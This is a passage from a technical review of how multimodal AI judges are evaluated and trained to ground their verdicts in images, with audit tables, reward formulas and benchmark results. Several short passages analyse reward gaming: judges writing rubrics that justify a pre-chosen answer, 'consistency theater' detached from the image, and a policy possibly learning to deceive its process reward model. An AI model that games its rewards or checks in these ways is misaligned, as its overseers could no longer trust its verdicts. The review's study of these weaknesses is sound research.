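Llama-3.2-Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters, gives the most extreme example. The 22 items come from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Each shows a map of the United States with one state highlighted and asks for its capital, and the edit highlights a different state. The judge scored the correct text higher every time, but none of its verdicts changed after the edits or the re-encoding. The edit-miss rate is therefore

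$$1.00-0.00-0.00=1.00$$

The judge's scores suggest that it noticed at least some of the edits, although its verdicts, taken literally, mean that it read every original map correctly and missed every edit. The average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edits, but scores rarely crossed the threshold between accepting and rejecting, so the verdicts stayed the same. GEDR compares the scores directly, so it can detect differences that the threshold hides. Khanbayov and Kurban also define a graded version of VGS without a threshold, but it depends on how each judge uses the scoring scale.

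They also asked the judge to report the relevant detail directly. Its accuracy was 0.86 below its GEDR of 1.00, which means it was correct for only about three of the 22 original maps. They attribute this gap to the threshold as well, but a threshold on verdicts can't explain a gap between direct answers and a comparison of scores. The judge may find it easier to recognise a correct statement about a map than to produce one. The GEDR of 1.00 is evidence that the judge used the maps, but not that it could read every map when asked.

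As a control for their image-swapping experiment, Shi and colleagues tested each model separately on the original and replacement images. Each model's accuracies on the two sets were within 6.3 points of each other, so harder replacement images couldn't explain the much larger losses after the swap.

### An audit of nine judges

Khanbayov and Kurban audited the nine judges on four datasets. Their main results come from 100 items from ChartQA, which has questions about charts, and 104 from HallusionBench, which tests for hallucination. People checked 50 edits from each of these two datasets and found them all valid. The other two datasets, 22 maps and 16 bar charts from MathVista, are much smaller. The table gives each judge's average over the four datasets, weighted equally despite their different sizes.

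| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Edit-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

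Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest judge in the main audit, had the highest VGS. VisualPRM-8B, the only one trained specifically to judge reasoning about images, came second despite its small size.

VGS was no higher than GEDR in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 16 bar charts, where the difference was well within the margin of error. Khanbayov and Kurban had seen this pattern before they worked out the explanation, so they wrote down a prediction for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before testing it. The prediction held on all four datasets.

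GEDR was above one half in 27 of the 36 combinations, which suggests that most of the judges used the images. The median ratio of $\pi_2$ to $\pi_1$ on ChartQA and HallusionBench was 0.54, which is the basis for the earlier finding that the typical judge follows only about half of the edits.

That estimate is less reliable because the third assumption fails on HallusionBench. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so a judge that misreads the original can only arrive at the false value. The published figures for ChartQA alone give a median of about 0.60.

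Khanbayov and Kurban also counted false alarms, defined as a VGS below 0.20 with a GEDR above one half. They found six:

| Judge | Dataset | VGS | GEDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | ScienceQA | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HallusionBench | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-8B | HallusionBench | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | HallusionBench | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3-8B | MathVista | 0.06 | 0.56 |
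| Llama-3.2-Vision | ChartQA | −0.05 | 0.51 |

They call all six cases certified, but that is too strong for some. A GEDR of 0.51 on 100 items, or 0.56 on 16, could easily come from guessing. When they gave the five open-weight judges only the text, GEDR reached 0.60 on HallusionBench and 0.64 on ScienceQA. Those scores could also come from guessing, but if the threshold were 0.64, only the first two cases in the table would still count as certified.

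The map items show how easily the wording can give the answer away. In an early version, the text or the question named the highlighted state, so a judge could spot a wrong capital from general knowledge. With the name removed, judges without the image still detected nearly every error, because the false capital was usually missing from the multiple-choice options. Fixing this reduced the dataset from 48 items to 22.

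### Negative results

A judge that selects answers for a training set or supplies a reward has to rank the correct answer first. Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether either score predicts how often a judge fails to. They gave eight judges the original image, a correct text and several wrong ones, and recorded which text each judge scored highest. On ChartQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a visually wrong text 11% of the time and Llama-3.2-Vision 71%. VisualPRM-8B had the highest average VGS but chose a wrong text in 42% of cases.

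VGS had no rank correlation with these selection errors on ChartQA and a correlation of −0.42 on ScienceQA. GEDR had a correlation of +0.60 on ChartQA and −0.66 on ScienceQA, so on ChartQA the judges that detected more errors tended to choose more wrong texts. With only eight judges, neither GEDR correlation was statistically significant, and the audit gives no basis for using either score to predict selection errors. Much of the change in sign between the datasets comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest GEDR on ChartQA (0.21) but made the fewest selection errors. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that it may abstain instead of telling the texts apart, which can leave the correct text in first place even when the judge has not detected an error.

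If judges miss edits because they are hard to see, larger edits should change more verdicts. The audit tested this by changing the height of a bar by different amounts in 511 ChartQA images. Larger edits didn't change more verdicts for three of the four judges. For the fourth, the increase was statistically significant but slight. The audit can estimate a gap between results on the original and edited images, but this experiment doesn't support the idea that the gap exists because the edits are small.

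The assumption that judges score both texts by the same rule also did not hold for three of the four judges. On the MathVista bar charts, these three gave correct texts about 7 to 9 points out of 10 when the text ended in "yes", but only 3 to 5 when it ended in "no".

Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to include GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. After seven rounds of improvements, only 70% of the edits were valid, below the 95% they required, so they left the dataset out. Recoloured objects were often hard to notice, and some scenes contained a second, unlabelled object of the same kind. Most of the evidence therefore comes from charts, diagrams and maps, and much less comes from scenes like the one with the mugs.

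### Why the image can matter but add little accuracy

As Zou and colleagues found, showing GPT-4o the image raised its accuracy by only 1.0 point on MLLM-as-a-Judge. In Khanbayov and Kurban's audit, blanking the image changed between 35% and 95% of GPT-4o's verdicts, depending on the dataset. The two results are compatible because, as noted earlier, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Let $a$ be a judge's accuracy with the image and $a_0$ its accuracy with a blank image, $x_0$. For any text $R$,

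$$|a-a_0| \le \Pr\big[v(X,R)\neq v(x_0,R)\big]$$

The accuracy gained from the image can't exceed the share of verdicts the image changes, but it can be much smaller. If the image changes 40 of 100 verdicts, 21 from wrong to right and 19 from right to wrong, accuracy rises by two percentage points.

The two texts in each of Khanbayov and Kurban's pairs are identical except for one detail, so only the image can show which is correct, unless the wording gives an accidental clue. The answers in Zou and colleagues' benchmarks come from different models and also vary in length and detail. A judge may correctly score "three mugs" above "four mugs" when the texts are otherwise identical, yet prefer a longer answer with the wrong count. GPT-4o scored the correct text higher in 58% of the ChartQA pairs and 63% of the HallusionBench pairs, but was 26% accurate on the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs in which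 people preferred the less informative answer.

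## What changes when the judge plans its checks before judging?

A judge that is swayed by extra detail might do better if it first worked out exactly where the two answers differ. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaRubric*, split the judgment into two steps, both carried out by the same MLLM:

1. As a planner, the model writes a neutral checklist for this particular pair, covering the points on which the answers disagree.
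2. As a verifier, it carries out the checks against the image and the question, then gives its verdict.

Reinforcement learning trains both roles together. EvalPlanner (2025), a text-only forerunner, also had a judge write an evaluation plan and carry it out before deciding. BIRCH instead writes a corrected text before it compares the answers, and MJ1 writes a description of the images. A checklist can contain only questions, so the planner doesn't have to state any facts about the photograph.

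For the mug pair, the planner might write:

> 1. How many mugs are on the table?
> 2. Is steam rising from any of them?

The verifier might then write:

> 1. There is a blue mug on the left, a white one beside the kettle and a green one near the edge, which makes three. Answer A is right and Answer B is wrong.
> 2. No steam is visible, so Answer B is wrong here too.
>
> Answer A is better.

DeltaRubric raised overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench by 22.6 points for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 18.8 points for the eight-billion-parameter version. These gains are relative to the untrained models, so they reflect both planning and training. Liu and colleagues also report a large advantage over standard baselines that don't use a checklist, which is better evidence that the planning itself helps.

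### Leading checks

Suppose the planner had written "Confirm that there are four mugs." This check assumes that Answer B's claim is true. As described earlier, a request that presupposes a false number can mislead a model that has counted the same objects correctly. A misled verifier would report four mugs and choose Answer B. The bias would return, but the verdict would appear to come from inspecting the photograph.

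The choice of checks can favour the wrong answer even if each check is neutral. Suppose the question asks how many mugs there are, and the checklist covers their number, material and arrangement, the table, and the steam. If an answer earns a point for each detail it gives correctly, Answer B scores four despite getting the number wrong, while the correct answer, "Three mugs.", scores one. To judge correctly, the verifier has to identify the number as the detail the question asked about. A planner that lists only direct contradictions avoids this problem, because the two answers contradict each other only on the number.

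### Why a reward for the verdict doesn't ensure a good plan

The simplest way to train a planner is to reward it whenever the verifier reaches the right verdict, but the verifier can be right despite a bad checklist or wrong despite a good one.

Suppose the verifier is right 80% of the time after a neutral checklist and 70% of the time after a leading one. If training samples one verdict after each, the neutral checklist earns the higher reward in 24% of cases and the leading one in 14%. The rewards are equal in the other 62%. Over many examples, training would favour neutral checklists, but the signal is weak. It disappears if the verifier can predict the label from the wording of the answers, because the checklist then makes no difference to the verdict.

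*Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a judge trained only on its verdicts may learn to write criteria that justify an answer it has already chosen.

### Giving the rubric to a second model

Their judge, Proxy-GRM, writes a rubric, assesses the answers on each criterion and gives a verdict. During training, a second model called the proxy receives the rubric along with the image, the question and both answers, and gives its own verdict. The proxy doesn't change while the judge trains. The judge's reward is

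$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{proxy}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{format}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is +1 if the judge's verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong, and $r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the same for the proxy's verdict. The format term is 1 or 0. The possible rewards for a correctly formatted output are:

| | Proxy right | Proxy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Judge wrong | 0.5 | −1.5 |

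A right verdict therefore earns only 0.5 if the proxy goes wrong with the same rubric.

The table below shows accuracy in per cent after each kind of training. All three judges started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The third benchmark, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, includes questions about safety and video.

| Training | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a larger model | 69.5 | 85.2 | 79.4 |
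| Then reinforcement learning without the proxy | 72.2 | 85.3 | 82.9 |
| Then reinforcement learning with the proxy | 75.2 | 85.6 | 82.9 |

The proxy added about three points on VL-RewardBench and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 36.9% on VL-RewardBench with rubrics it wrote itself. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training, and the same may be true of DeltaRubric's gains over its untrained base models.

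The proxy reward is also an imperfect measure of the rubric's quality. The proxy is given the image and both answers, so it can reach the right verdict even if the rubric is useless. A rubric can also reveal the judge's choice, for example with an instruction to prefer the shorter answer. If that choice is right, the rubric earns the full proxy reward without containing any useful checks.

Qiu and colleagues also gave rubrics to models that had not written them. UnifiedReward-SFT, an existing judge, scored as follows on VL-RewardBench:

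| Source of the rubric | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No generated rubric | 66.1 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.0 |
| UnifiedReward-SFT itself | 63.6 |
| Proxy-GRM trained without the proxy | 67.8 |
| Proxy-GRM trained with the proxy | 69.9 |

The worst rubrics lowered accuracy by 17 points, while the best raised it by less than four. Rubrics from the judge trained without the proxy were still useful. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the evaluator, they led to 66.4% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for rubrics from the judge trained with the proxy. Rewarding only the verdict can therefore lead to useful rubrics, at least after a judge has learned to imitate a stronger model, but it doesn't guarantee them. These results don't rule out that some rubrics helped by hinting at the answer.

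The proxy's training also affected the judge's score. When Qiu and colleagues gave the proxy further reinforcement learning that rewarded only its verdicts, the judge trained with it scored 73.4% on VL-RewardBench instead of 75.2%. They suggest that such training teaches a model to reach the right verdict by flawed reasoning, which makes the model a less reliable test of a rubric.

The best rubric in the published example contains weighted general criteria, such as contextual relevance. A judge could use such a criterion to compare two answers, but wouldn't learn from it that it needs to count the mugs.

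### Training the judge to reject misleading rubrics

A bad rubric can do so much harm that a judge also needs to be able to tell when to ignore one. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained text-only judges to do this. They first measured the harm on 300 comparisons where the worse answer was more polished in style. A judge based on Qwen3-8B was 61.0% accurate without a rubric, 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly and 49.3% with rubrics it rated poorly. GPT-5 based its ratings partly on how well a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, which probably widened the gap.

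C2 identifies good and bad rubrics by their effect on the judge. Let $c$ be the question and both answers, $l$ the correct verdict, $\bar l$ the wrong one and $r$ a rubric. The judge's margin in favour of the correct verdict is

$$m(r) = \log\frac{p(l\mid c,r)}{p(\bar l\mid c,r)}$$

and $m_\emptyset$ is its margin without a rubric. A rubric is helpful if $m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset)$ and misleading if $m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$.

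The same calculation would work for a judge with images. Suppose that, without a rubric, a judge gives the correct answer, "Three mugs.", a 60% chance of being the better one (a margin of 0.41). A neutral checklist that raises this to 90% (a margin of 2.20) is helpful, and a leading checklist that lowers it to 30% (a margin of −0.85) is misleading. A checklist that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge still favours the correct answer. Unlike the proxy reward, this method gives no credit to a rubric that leaves the judge's preference unchanged.

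For each comparison, Kawabata and Sugawara sample 16 rubrics and keep the most helpful and the most misleading. They train a rubric writer to produce the helpful kind. They reward the judge for reaching the right verdict and for correctly labelling the rubric as helpful or misleading. In use, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, it judges the answers again without that rubric.

Using rubrics selectively made C2 much less sensitive to bad ones. When the share of highly rated rubrics fell from 90% to 10%, the accuracy of an ordinary judge based on Qwen3-8B dropped from 73% to 52%, while C2's dropped from 76% to 70%. Across four benchmarks, C2 averaged 78.5% and the ordinary judge 74.7%. C2 used about 2.5 times as many tokens, but on one benchmark it was still about two points ahead when the ordinary judge used as much computation through majority voting. The version of C2 based on a weaker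 model, Tulu3-8B, gained less from selective use of rubrics and seemed to reject some useful ones.

Rejecting bad checks may be harder with images. A judge can reject "Confirm that there are four mugs" if it recognises the leading wording or sees only three mugs. If the false count is worded less obviously and the judge misreads the photograph, it has no reason to reject the check. C2's labels also depend only on whether a rubric moves the judge towards the right answer. In a dataset like POVID, where the wrong answer is often the one with irrelevant description, a rubric that penalises description would count as helpful even if it never mentions the image.

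A trusted reference answer can expose some bad checks before they are used. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses checklists to reward a policy, and it instructs the model that writes them to confirm that the reference answer meets every essential criterion. If the reference is "three mugs", a check that requires four would fail this test.

### Replacing written criticism with boxes

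A judge's criticism is easier to check if it has a fixed form. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, apply this idea to a related task, deciding whether an image matches a prompt. If the prompt asks for a red mug and the image shows a blue one, the judge should answer "false" and draw a box around the blue mug. A program then compares this box, $B$, with a labelled box, $B^*$, by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover:

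$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B\cap B^*|}{|B\cup B^*|}$$

If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, for a score of 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues compared this reward for boxes with one for written explanations, which another language model scored against reference explanations. On ViVerBench, a test of judging whether images are correct, the boxes raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 65.4% to 67.1% and the explanations raised it to 67.0%. These accuracies are practically the same, although the paper concludes that boxes outperform text. The clear advantage of boxes is speed, since computing the reward took 0.02 milliseconds per sample instead of 20, and each training step took 8.7 minutes instead of 11.1. With boxes, the judge also can't earn a higher reward for a bad explanation that another model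 wrongly scores as correct.

In this first version, the judge earned a reward for its box only if its verdict was also right. Zhang and colleagues then rewarded verdicts and boxes separately, training only verdicts on some examples and only boxes on copies of the mismatched examples. Overall accuracy rose further, to 68.0%. On counting, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 48.9% before training, 52.3% with the combined reward and 56.5% with separate rewards. An older seven-billion-parameter model improved more on counting, from 52.7% to 71.0% with separate rewards, but its score in a robotics category fell from 72.8% to 58.9%.

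With separate rewards, a judge can also learn to locate errors and give correct verdicts without basing one on the other. The combined reward discouraged this by giving little credit for a correct "false" verdict unless the judge could also show where the error was. Using boxes also requires someone to label the location of each error in the training data, and some errors, such as a missing mug, don't have an obvious location.

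### Planning before seeing the answer

A planner that reads both answers can copy a false claim from one of them into its checklist. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the judge describe what success would look like before it sees the work. The judges in this study assess AI agents that carry out tasks on websites and computers. Such a judge sees the task, screenshots and the agent's actions, and it often approves failed attempts, a tendency the paper calls agreement bias.

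Their method, Self-Grounded Verification, has two steps:

1. The judge sees the task and the opening screenshot and describes how people typically accomplish such a task.
2. It then sees the whole attempt alongside its own description and gives a verdict.

If the task is to buy the cheapest phone case, the description might include sorting the products by price. An agent that bought the first search result without sorting would then be easy to spot.

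The table shows how several judges changed on about 1,300 attempts, in per cent.

| Judge | Failed attempts approved | Successful attempts approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60 → 35 | 96 → 92 | 60 → 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 → 24 | 94 → 88 | 68 → 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49 → 30 | 93 → 89 | 65 → 76 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 56 → 46 | 92 → 89 | 60 → 65 |
| GPT-5 | 22 → 13 | 86 → 85 | 81 → 86 |

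Over-approval fell for every judge, by up to 25 percentage points, but most judges also rejected a few more successful attempts. Some of those rejections are reasonable, because the scripts that define success in these tests sometimes accept an agent that bought the first product it found without checking that it was the cheapest.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 47% of failures when judging in the ordinary way, 48% with a majority vote over eight assessments, 53% with criteria that people had written for the benchmark, and 71% with Self-Grounded Verification. Andrade and colleagues also found that the method worked less well when the judge wrote its description and verdict in a single step, because it tended to fit the description to the attempt it was judging.

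The better judge also gave agents more useful feedback. An ordinary judge's feedback raised an agent's success rate on the web tasks from 45% to 46%, while feedback from a judge using the two-step method raised it to 54%.

Preparing without seeing the answers doesn't always help, as Zou and colleagues found when they had GPT-4o judge answers against a short answer of its own. A description of how to do the task may be safer than an answer because it allows different solutions.

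If the answers are hidden from the planner, it can miss differences between them. Given only the question about mugs, a planner could include a check of the count, but it would have no reason to include one for steam, which appears only in Answer B. DeltaRubric's planner must see both answers to find where they disagree, so it needs some other protection against repeating their claims.

### What if the model misreads the image in both roles?

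The main objection to using one model as both planner and verifier is that it has the same visual limitations in both roles. The plan can include counting the mugs, but if the model mistakes a sugar bowl for a mug, the verifier will still count four when there are only three.

Park and colleagues' measured rates of misreading and anchoring roughly indicate how much a checklist could help, because a neutral check resembles their direct question about the image. If a checklist eliminated every anchoring error and changed nothing else, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate would fall from 30.5% to 14.0%. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because a verifier that can still see the answers may follow them during the checks.

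Using one model for both roles also makes their agreement less informative. Suppose two models each misread 20% of photographs. If their errors are independent, both misread only 4% of them. A single model used twice may misread the same 20% both times. For Proxy-GRM, Qiu and colleagues suggest treating a verdict as highly reliable when the judge and the proxy agree, but they trained both from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the two may well misread the same images.

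Andrade and colleagues report that many of the errors left after Self-Grounded Verification come from how models combine vision and language, and they suggest adding specialised vision models. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) moves in this direction with a planner that chooses which separate scoring functions to run on an answer. The planner is instructed to include one for visual grounding in almost every case. For a counting question, it might add an exact comparison with the known number.

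*A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (2026) uses several independent verifiers and treats their disagreement as a warning. For example, a visual verifier might give a reasoning step a score of 0.9 because the objects it mentions are present, while a logical verifier gives it 0.2 because it is incoherent. Averaging the scores to 0.55 would make the step look acceptable. The method improved results on six benchmarks, but it would miss an error if all the verifiers misread an image in the same way, because they would not disagree.

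The planner and verifier can be different models, and the planner may not need to be the stronger one. Andrade and colleagues found that descriptions of success written by weaker models also helped stronger judges, including judges from other model families. A small model could therefore write the checklist, and whichever model reads images best could do the checks.

Training can also improve how well a model reads images. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to give verdicts and draw boxes around errors, its accuracy at finding objects from a description rose from 83.1% to 86.6% on a separate set of tests. DeltaRubric's joint training might have a similar effect, but we can't tell from its higher score on VL-RewardBench, because better questions would also raise the score.

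## How can a verdict be tied to observations of the image?

A checklist tells a judge what to look for, but the judge can still give a verdict that doesn't follow from what it finds. *MJ1* tries to close this gap by having the judge write down what the images show and refer back to those notes. The judge works through five stages in a single response:

1. It describes each image.
2. It lists the claims that each answer makes.
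3. It checks each claim against its descriptions.
4. It compares the answers on criteria for the task, such as accuracy and completeness.
5. It gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

For the mug photograph, the first stage might produce the description "a blue mug, a white one and a green one". In the third stage, this description matches the claim of three mugs but not the claim of four. The judge writes the description first because its attention to the image tends to fall as it writes.

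As with BIRCH, the judge reads both answers before it writes its description, so it can copy "four mugs" from the longer answer.

The developers first tried the five stages as a prompt, without training. They compared it with a prompt that let the same model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, reason freely, using 500 pairs from each of two MMRB2 tasks. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. The gain on reasoning is about eight pairs in 500, which could be chance. The paper also reports that the same untrained model scored 57.3% on all 1,000 reasoning pairs, higher than with either prompt on the smaller sample.

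### Rewarding consistent scores

The developers then trained the model to imitate worked assessments and continued with GRPO. The reward has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{cons}}$$

The format reward is at most 0.2, divided equally among 11 required sections. The correctness reward is 1 if the preferred answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. The consistency reward is also 1 or 0, and it comes from a second, partial judgment:

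1. A program exchanges Answers A and B in the prompt.
2. It also exchanges the labels in the judge's existing descriptions, claims and checks, so that everything written about Answer A now refers to Answer B.
3. It deletes the comparison on the criteria and the scores.
4. The judge continues from that point and writes a new comparison and new scores.
5. The consistency reward is 1 if the judge now prefers the other letter, which means that it still prefers the same answer.

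An output with the right format can therefore earn four different combinations:

| | Same answer preferred after the swap | Preference changes |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Verdict wrong | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Before the developers added the consistency reward, the model chose Answer A about twice as often as Answer B, even though the two were correct equally often. The reward mostly removed this difference.

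The trained judge reached 77.0% on MMRB2, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, while using only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, untrained | 60.0 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| MJ1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.0 |
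| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |

MJ1 leads on the two tasks that supplied 50,000 of its 70,000 training pairs. Gemini 3 Pro is ahead on reasoning, the task closest to the mug example. The paper reports no accuracy for a model trained without the five stages or without the consistency reward, so either may account for little of the 18.5-point gain over the untrained model.

### Does consistency require looking?

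The developers argue that the reward favours grounded judges. They say a judge that makes up its observations will reach arbitrary conclusions about the claims and won't reliably prefer the same answer when the answers swap places.

The swap doesn't test this, because it keeps the original descriptions and checks. Suppose the judge copies "four mugs" into its description. It then marks the shorter answer's claim of three as false and the longer answer's claim of four as true, so it prefers the longer answer. The relabelled checks still favour that answer after the swap, so the judge prefers it again and earns the consistency reward. Its total is 1.2, the same as for a judge that chose the right answer but changed its preference after the swap. The consistency reward therefore tests only whether the scores follow the written reasoning, which may be wrong about the photograph.

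Only the correctness reward can push the model to look at the image, and only on pairs where the wording doesn't reveal the label. The developers acknowledge this limit and concede that a model could produce "consistency theater", coherent assessments that don't depend on the image. They consider this difficult for the model because it has to commit to its observations before it writes the claims and checks. But both answers are already in the prompt, so the model can write observations that fit the answer it will choose.

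An experiment with the untrained model gives some support to each side. The developers ran the five-stage prompt with the right images, with images shuffled between samples and with a blank grey square. Consistency was highest with the right images and lowest with the shuffled ones. They suggest that the model described the shuffled images accurately, so its descriptions conflicted with the answers. With a blank square, it could invent observations that happened to fit.

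This model's descriptions therefore depended on the images it received. But invented observations led to more consistent scores than accurate descriptions of the wrong scene, so a judge can score more consistently by inventing details that the answers suggest. Training might strengthen this tendency, but the experiment didn't include the trained judge.

The swap also leaves the photograph unchanged, whereas Khanbayov and Kurban's audit edits the image to make a false text true. A stricter test would add a fourth mug to the photograph and have the judge start again, beginning with the description. As a training reward, however, this test would penalise judges for missing edits even if they read ordinary photographs well, a weakness it would share with Khanbayov and Kurban's grounding score.

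### Scoring individual steps

MJ1 judges complete answers. In a long solution, a single misreading can make every later step wrong, even if the steps follow logically. A process reward model scores each step separately, which can show where a solution went wrong. VisualPRM-8B, one of the nine judges in Khanbayov and Kurban's audit, is a process reward model.

Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, describe one called Perceval, which looks only for perceptual errors. It compares each claim in a response with the image and copies out the phrases that are wrong. When a policy trains with GRPO, every token in those phrases gets a lower advantage than the rest of the response:

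$$\hat A'_{i,t} = \hat A_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\,|\hat A_i|$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if token $t$ of response $i$ belongs to a flagged phrase and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. An advantage of +0.77 becomes +0.69 for the flagged tokens, and one of −1.29 becomes −1.42. If a response reaches the right final answer but mentions steam that isn't in the image, training still reinforces the words about steam, but slightly less than the other words.

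These penalties improved accuracy only slightly. On V-Star, which has 191 questions about small objects in large images, a three-billion-parameter policy scored 83.2% with the penalties and 80.1% with ordinary GRPO, a difference of six questions. A seven-billion-parameter policy answered four more questions correctly with the penalties than with ordinary GRPO. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.3 lowered the smaller policy's score to 78.5%, which Min and colleagues attribute to harmless words inside the flagged phrases.

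Perceval can also help after training. When it finds an error, it cuts the response off just before the wrong phrase and has the policy continue from there. With up to 16 attempts, this raised the smaller policy's score on V-Star to 89.5%, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote over 16 responses.

Min and colleagues also checked whether the policy had learned to deceive Perceval. The share of responses with flagged errors fell at first and then levelled off, and they argue that it would have kept falling if the policy were deceiving Perceval. However, Perceval did the flagging, so the share doesn't include any errors Perceval missed.

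### Matching a solution with facts from the image

Perceval has to examine the image again for every response. Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV) extracts the relevant facts once and uses them for all candidate solutions. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, designed it for mathematical problems with images:

1. The model solving the problem writes its solution in steps. With each step, it states the visual fact that the step relies on, or "null" if the step doesn't need the image.
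2. A separate model, the extractor, lists numbers, relations and structures that it finds in the image. It receives the image and the question but not the solutions.
3. A program compares each visual claim with this list and gives it a support score $p_j$ between 0 and 1.
4. A verifier scores each step. If the claims match the list poorly, EVPV shrinks the scores of the steps that rely on the image.

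Suppose the question is how much coffee the mugs hold in total if each holds 300 millilitres. A solution gives the number of mugs as four and multiplies 300 by four. The extractor lists three mugs, so the claim of four gets a support score of 0. The multiplication doesn't need the image, so its score stays the same.

EVPV combines the support scores of all $M$ claims in a solution into one reliability score:

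$$r = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M}(p_j+\epsilon)\Big)^{1/M}, \qquad \epsilon=10^{-6}$$

This is a geometric mean, so one unsupported claim lowers it sharply. Let $u_t$ be the verifier's probability that step $t$ is correct. The step's base reward is $R_t^{\text{base}}=2u_t-1$, and its final reward is

$$R_t=\begin{cases}R_t^{\text{base}} & \text{if the step doesn't rely on the image}\\ \sigma\big(10(r-0.5)\big)\,R_t^{\text{base}} & \text{if it does}\end{cases}$$

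The factor in the second line is called the gate. Suppose the solution also claims that the mugs are on a table, and that this claim has a support score of 0.9. Together with the unsupported claim of four mugs, this claim gives a reliability of about 0.001 and a gate of 0.007, which reduces the counting step's base reward from 0.8 to 0.005. If the extractor had also found four mugs, with a confidence of 0.95, the gate would be 0.99 and the reward would barely change.

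The matching program accepts numbers that differ by less than 15%. This tolerance makes sense for lengths and angles but not for counts. The program would reject a claim of four mugs when the list has three, but accept a claim of eight when the list has seven.

To choose among solutions, EVPV combines the rewards of all $T$ steps:

$$\text{Score}=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\frac{1+R_t}{2}+\epsilon\Big)\Big)^{1/T}$$

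The gate also shrinks negative rewards. A step with a base reward of −0.8 contributes 0.10 to this mean without the gate and 0.50 when the gate is nearly closed. EVPV treats a failed match as a reason to disregard the verifier rather than as evidence that the solution is wrong. If the verifier has already penalized the false count, the failed match can move the solution up in the ranking.

### Does the gate explain the gains?

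Wang and colleagues tested EVPV on VisualProcessBench, which has labels marking individual solution steps as right or wrong. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong steps. They trained their own verifier, EVPV-PRM, and added EVPV to existing judges.

| Judge | Alone | With EVPV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 58.2 | 59.3 |
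| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 58.5 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 62.0 | – |
| EVPV-PRM | – | 67.5 |

The gate can't have produced these gains, because a step counts as right if its reward is above zero, and the gate multiplies the reward by a positive number, which never changes its sign. But the judges with EVPV also received the extractor's list as text, which could change their verdicts. However, Wang and colleagues report that macro-F1 varied by up to 0.7 points with the gate's threshold, which doesn't follow from their formulas.

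They also had three InternVL2.5 models write eight solutions to each problem in several benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of a single solution and of the solution each process reward model chose.

| Solver | Single solution | Chosen by VisualPRM | Chosen by EVPV-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32.8 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| 26B | 37.2 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| 38B | 45.4 | 50.7 | 55.2 |

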